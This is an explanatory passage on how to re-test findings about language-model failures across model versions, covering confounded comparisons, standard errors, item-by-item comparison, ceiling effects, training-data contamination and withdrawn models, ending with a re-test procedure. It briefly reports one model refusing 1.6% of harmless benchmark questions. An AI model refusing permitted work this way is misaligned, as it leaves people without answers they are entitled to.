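*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) compared a Qwen model with a Gemma model, but the prompt template, the reasoning format and several other things changed along with the model. The study therefore can't identify which of them caused the difference in results. Comparisons between two releases of one model can have the same problem. These seven parts of a test matter most:

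| Part of the test | How a change can create progress | How a change can hide progress |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The new items are easier, or are ones the older model was known to fail | The new items are harder |
| Wording | The new prompt contains a hint | The new prompt adds a confusing word, such as "really" |
| Answer options | Fewer options make guessing more successful | Extra options are too similar to tell apart |
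| Scoring rule | The new rule also accepts "Undeterminable" | The new rule requires every related answer to be right |
| Grader | The new grader is more lenient | The new grader rejects right answers in unexpected words |
| Output limit | A higher limit lets the newer model finish, while the older one was cut off | A lower limit cuts off the newer model |
| Reasoning effort | Only the newer model runs at its highest setting | Only the older model runs at its highest setting |

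Identical settings don't always make a comparison fair, though. An output limit that an older model never reached could cut off a newer one that writes out long reasoning, as may have happened in Gong and colleagues' study. The limit should be high enough that neither model reaches it.

Testing a new model only on the questions an older model got wrong can show progress even when nothing has improved. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. It will get about 20 wrong in one run. If a researcher gives the same model those 20 questions again, it will get about 16 right, an apparent rise from 0% to 80%. The same effect will exaggerate a newer model's progress, so a fair re-test needs the full original set of questions.

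Early claims that failures had disappeared relied partly on reworded prompts. In *Language models and psychological sciences*, Sartori and Orrù (2023) wrote that most reported failures of earlier models no longer occurred in GPT-4, or went away with a suitable prompt. Their evidence was mostly single exchanges. In one, GPT-3.5 was given Ullman's story about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". It first answered "chocolate", but switched to popcorn when told to "reflect carefully again". It also answered correctly if the story said that the character "reads the label and looks at the bag". The first change hints that the answer was wrong, and the second supplies the step that the story was meant to test. These results show that GPT-3.5 could reach the right answer with help, but not that it would do so on the original question.

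Reasoning effort is harder to keep constant than it seems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote sets of four similar questions that most people find easy. Their main score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly on four tries each, which means 16 right answers out of 16. These are the results for two OpenAI models, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets:

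| Model | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% (65) | 83.4% (382) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% (14) | 92.4% (204) |

At the highest setting, the newer model is nine points better. At low effort it is almost seven points worse, though that difference could be due to chance. The settings have the same names in both models, but at "low" GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning was less than a quarter as long. Comparing the two models only at low effort would not have shown the improvement. Readers often can't check for this, because only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

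How a test counts missing answers can also change a model's score. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. It scored 63.0%, and would have scored 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers had counted as correct. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead excluded answers that hit the output limit. That avoids counting an unfinished answer as a mistake, but it may remove the hardest questions, which tend to need the longest answers. Reporting the number of missing answers separately lets readers see how much either choice could affect the score.

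Kelly and colleagues checked their grader by having a second AI model, from a different company, read the answers it had rejected. The second model judged only 3% of them possibly correct. This suggests that the grader wrongly rejected few answers, but the check didn't cover answers it may have wrongly accepted.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with everything fixed, a score depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. If a model has accuracy p on n unrelated items, the standard error of its score is:

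SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true accuracy is likely to be within about two standard errors of the score. For two scores from earlier sections:

- GPT-4o confirmed 64.4% of 500 false beliefs. The standard error is √(0.644 × 0.356/500), or about 2.1 points, so the likely range is 60% to 69%.
- GPT-5.5 had an all-correct score of 67.4% on 174 FANToM question sets. The standard error is about 3.6 points, and the likely range is 60% to 74%.

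The second range is probably too narrow because FANToM has 870 question sets for only 256 conversations, and a model that misreads a conversation may fail several of the sets about it. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by treating each set of four similar questions as one unit when they calculate their margins of error.

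For two models tested on different items, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both models score around 65%, such a comparison needs about 1,400 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, but only about 90 per model to detect a 20-point one.

When both models answer the same items, comparing them item by item is usually more precise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirmed 345 of KaBLE's 500 false beliefs and GPT-4o confirmed 322, a difference of 4.6 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different items gives a standard error of 3.0 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But the same totals could come from very different patterns of answers. Here are two invented ones:

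| | Both right | Only GPT-4o right | Only Claude right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 312 | 10 | 33 | 145 |
| Pattern 2 | 242 | 80 | 103 | 75 |

Only the items on which the models disagree reveal which is better. If b is the number only Claude got right and c the number only GPT-4o got right, then:

- Difference = (b − c)/n
- SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The standard error is 1.3 points in pattern 1, where Claude is clearly better, and 2.7 points in pattern 2, where the difference could be due to chance. Publishing every answer as well as the totals would let others make this comparison.

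Comparing models question by question also shows where the newer one got worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small Qwen models the same 2,000 academic questions ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3, with reliable improvement on 306 questions and reliable decline on 254. Qwen 3 did better in physics, economics and psychology but worse in law. Randomly swapping the versions' labels could produce as many as 254 declines, so that number alone is weak evidence that the update did harm. But the typical changed question shifted by nine right answers out of ten, which is hard to explain by chance on any one question.

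Asking each question only once can miss such changes. For a pair of Llama models, Cacioli found that a single run at temperature 0 missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. Of the questions whose results seemed to change in that run, 25% had not reliably changed. KaBLE also takes one answer per question at temperature 0, so it may not detect that a model has become somewhat less likely to deny a user's belief.

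Sheng and Lu use the term "negative flip" for a question that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong. They studied five updates within families of small open-weight models, with average gains of 4 to 20 points. The older versions solved between 121 and 296 of a set of short programming tasks, and the newer ones failed 17 to 40 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that negative flips were more common when the overall improvement was small. A slightly higher average on a belief test could therefore hide new errors on stories the older model got right, such as true-belief controls.

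### Testing whether a true-false gap has changed

A true-false gap combines two scores, and a change in the gap combines four, so the uncertainty adds up. The standard error of one model's gap is:

SE(gap) = √(p_T(1 − p_T)/n_T + p_F(1 − p_F)/n_F)

where T stands for true claims and F for false ones. GPT-4o's gap on KaBLE was 33.8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 30.0, with standard errors of about 2.2 and 2.1. The difference between the gaps is 3.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it is well within the range of chance, even though each gap on its own is unmistakable.

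With the individual answers, the test can be more precise:

1. For each claim, record +1 if only the newer model was right, −1 if only the older one was, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average these numbers separately for true and false claims.
3. Subtract the average for false claims from the average for true ones. The result is the change in the gap, and a negative number means that it shrank.
4. Divide the variance of the numbers in each group by the number of claims in that group, add the two results and take the square root. This gives the standard error.

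If the gap is statistically significant in the older model but not in the newer one, that doesn't show that the failure has gone. Suppose the older model has a gap of 6 points and the newer one a gap of 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first gap is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test can't measure further progress once models get nearly everything right. *A benchmark of expert level academic questions* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge on which language models now score above 90%. The plain Sally-Anne story can't measure further progress either, for the same reason.

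Kelly and colleagues show that a model with a high score can still answer inconsistently. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, six times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average chance of getting all 16 answers right, across four tries at each of four similar questions, was 86%. This measure is strict. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, its chance of four right answers on that question alone is one in three, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four tries leave out the failure.

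If errors were scattered at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A model that sometimes gets a question right has some ability to answer it, but a user who asks once can't rely on getting the right answer.

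These results don't transfer directly to belief tests. Most of the questions include an image, and visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model either missed a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. Models make the same type of error on altered false-belief stories.

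Harder test items can reveal a weakness that doesn't show when a model scores near the maximum. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and others showed that language models did better on common tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than on rare versions of them, such as sorting words into reverse order. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, re-ran some of these tests on o1-preview, which did about equally well on both versions. When they made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

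The true-false gap is also hard to interpret when accuracy is high, because it has to shrink as both scores approach 100%. On KaBLE's first-person questions, newer models had a slightly smaller average gap than older ones, but they made about twelve times as many errors on false claims as on true ones, compared with about five times as many for older models. Reporting both accuracies lets readers calculate the gap and the error ratio.

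### Questions in the training data

A newer model may do well on a published test because its training data included the questions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit by Simone Balloccu and others, who reviewed 255 studies that used ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models in one year. The audit doesn't establish that OpenAI trained on those items or that the right answers were included with them. But as Trott and colleagues point out, outsiders have almost no way to check whether a closed model was trained on a test's questions.

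Researchers can use new test items to check indirectly whether a newer model's gains come from familiarity with published ones. Suppose a newer model beats an older one by 30 points on published false-belief stories but by only 10 on new stories of the same kind. If the older model scores the same on both sets, the extra 20 points probably come from familiarity with the published stories. Keeping some questions secret also helps, and Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544. But those questions are no longer entirely secret once researchers send them to a company's model.

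### Averages over different mixes of models

Average scores can differ between "older" and "newer" models even if no type of model has improved. If large models always score 90% on a test and small ones 50%, a study with one large and three small older models would report an average of 60% for them. If its newer models were three large and one small, they would average 80%. The 20-point rise would come entirely from the choice of models.

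Models released at about the same time can also differ widely. All 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' study came out between late July and November 2026, but their chances of getting 16 out of 16 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The newer models tested on KaBLE scored from 14% to 94% on users' false beliefs.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) separates the effects of model generation and size in a study of bias. It compares advanced models with older ones of similar size, and large models with smaller ones of the same generation, while allowing for differences between model families. The same approach would help with belief tests. If a company has released only one size of a model, that model's direct predecessor is a better comparison than an average over other companies' models.

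### Models that change or disappear

A closed model can change while keeping its name. Cacioli cites a study by Lingjiao Chen and others in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A name can also cover more than one model. Iacono (2026) reports in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that, according to Anthropic, requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Only seven of the 40 studies Iacono examined gave a dated model version or a similarly exact identifier.

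When a company withdraws a model, nobody can test it on new items or with a different prompt. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but Google withdrew it before the final evaluation and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the results. This problem is also common in medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that, among studies that named a model family in the title or abstract, 62.1% of randomised trials had studied a discontinued one, compared with 15.6% of preprints.

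The original 2023 version of Trott and colleagues' false-belief study tested only one OpenAI model, which the company later withdrew. The new version used the same passages to test 41 open-weight models, which anyone can keep and test again. Later researchers will be able to repeat the new study exactly, though it can't show how the withdrawn model would have answered a new question.

### Score, type of error and explanation

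A finding about a model can include a score, a type of error and an explanation. On KaBLE, GPT-4o scored 64.4% on false first-person beliefs, and it denied beliefs mainly when the claim was false. A possible explanation is task confusion, meaning that the model judged the claim instead of confirming the belief. Any one of these could hold for a newer model even if the others don't.

Scores seem to go out of date fastest, because any improvement can change them. On Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found that the failure rate in ordinary chatbot conversations fell from 41.7% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to under 10% with newer models.

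The type of error often lasts longer. Most of the remaining failures in that study were still "invisible", meaning that users gave no sign of noticing them. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) ran AI agents three times each before and after an update and looked for differences larger than the variation between runs. Repeating steps was the only specific type of failure that clearly became less common.

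*ProbeLLM* (2026) maps failures across generations of OpenAI models and finds that some clusters disappear in newer models while others persist. On belief tests, the error can also reverse. For example, o1-preview began to treat well-informed characters as mistaken.

An explanation of a model's errors can apply to newer models for longest if the cause it identifies is still present and it predicts where errors will occur. McCoy and colleagues argued that models learn by predicting the next word and so do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They had tested this on earlier models, and found that o1-preview often scored higher but showed the same pattern of errors, despite its reasoning training. When decoding a simple cipher, o1-preview was right 92% of the time if the hidden message was a very likely sentence and 47% of the time if it was a very unlikely one.

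*LatentMD* (2026) gives an example in which even the score hardly changed. In Markdown, a simple formatting language, the same mark opens and closes a block of code, so a block inside another can end the outer one too early. When prompts forced models to wrap text in such a block, the original nine failed 95.5% of the time, and six of seven newer ones failed 96% to 99.7% of the time. If this explanation is right, models should also have trouble with Python's triple quotation marks, which work similarly, and the newer models did. They had no trouble with JSON, a data format without this ambiguity.

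The newer models did add such blocks much less often when they had a choice. A study that looked only at those cases could therefore have found progress, even though the models were no better at the underlying task. Similarly, an assistant might stop denying users' beliefs in ordinary conversation because it rarely comments on them, but still fail when asked about them directly.

An explanation can also seem to hold for new models because nobody has tested it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes gaps in theory of mind partly to the architecture of language models. If architecture were the main cause of the KaBLE failure, all models with the same basic architecture should fail, but Gemma 3 27B correctly confirmed that the user held a stated false belief in 97% of cases. Task confusion is a better supported explanation, because a one-sentence instruction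 changed the error rate as expected, but it still needs to be tested on the closed models of 2026.

Iacono proposes a similar ranking, in which claims about current capabilities need updating most urgently and patterns of error may remain when scores change. But this is a proposal for reporting research, and Iacono did not measure how long findings last. The re-tests described here are also a small and possibly biased sample, since a failure that persists in a new model makes a more interesting paper than one that has disappeared.

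### How to re-test an old finding

Re-tests are rare. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor model. For a finding about belief or knowledge, a re-test could go as follows:

1. **State the finding exactly.** Decide whether it is about a score, a type of error or an explanation, and write down in advance what result would count as the failure having gone.
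2. **Reproduce the old result.** Run the original questions on the original model or, if it is no longer available, on an open-weight model from the same study. If the score doesn't match, find out why before testing anything newer.
3. **Run the newer model on the same questions.** Keep the wording, options, scoring rule and grader. Record the exact version, the date and the number of missing answers, and set the output limit high enough that answers don't get cut off.
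4. **Vary the reasoning effort.** Use at least a low and a high setting, and switch thinking off if the model allows it.
5. **Add controls and new items.** A false-belief story needs its true-belief version, and a question about a false claim needs a matching one about a true claim. Write some new items of each kind and give them to both models.
6. **Ask each question several times.** Cacioli estimates that three tries are enough for a fairly reliable result on each question. Report how often the model is right every time as well as its average.
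7. **Compare the models item by item.** Count the changes in both directions, and test whether the gap itself has changed.
8. **Test the explanation by changing its supposed cause.** For task confusion, add the instruction not to check the facts. If the newer model still denies users' false beliefs and the instruction no longer helps, the old explanation may not apply to it. Include some questions whose right answer is "no", in case the instruction only makes the model more agreeable.
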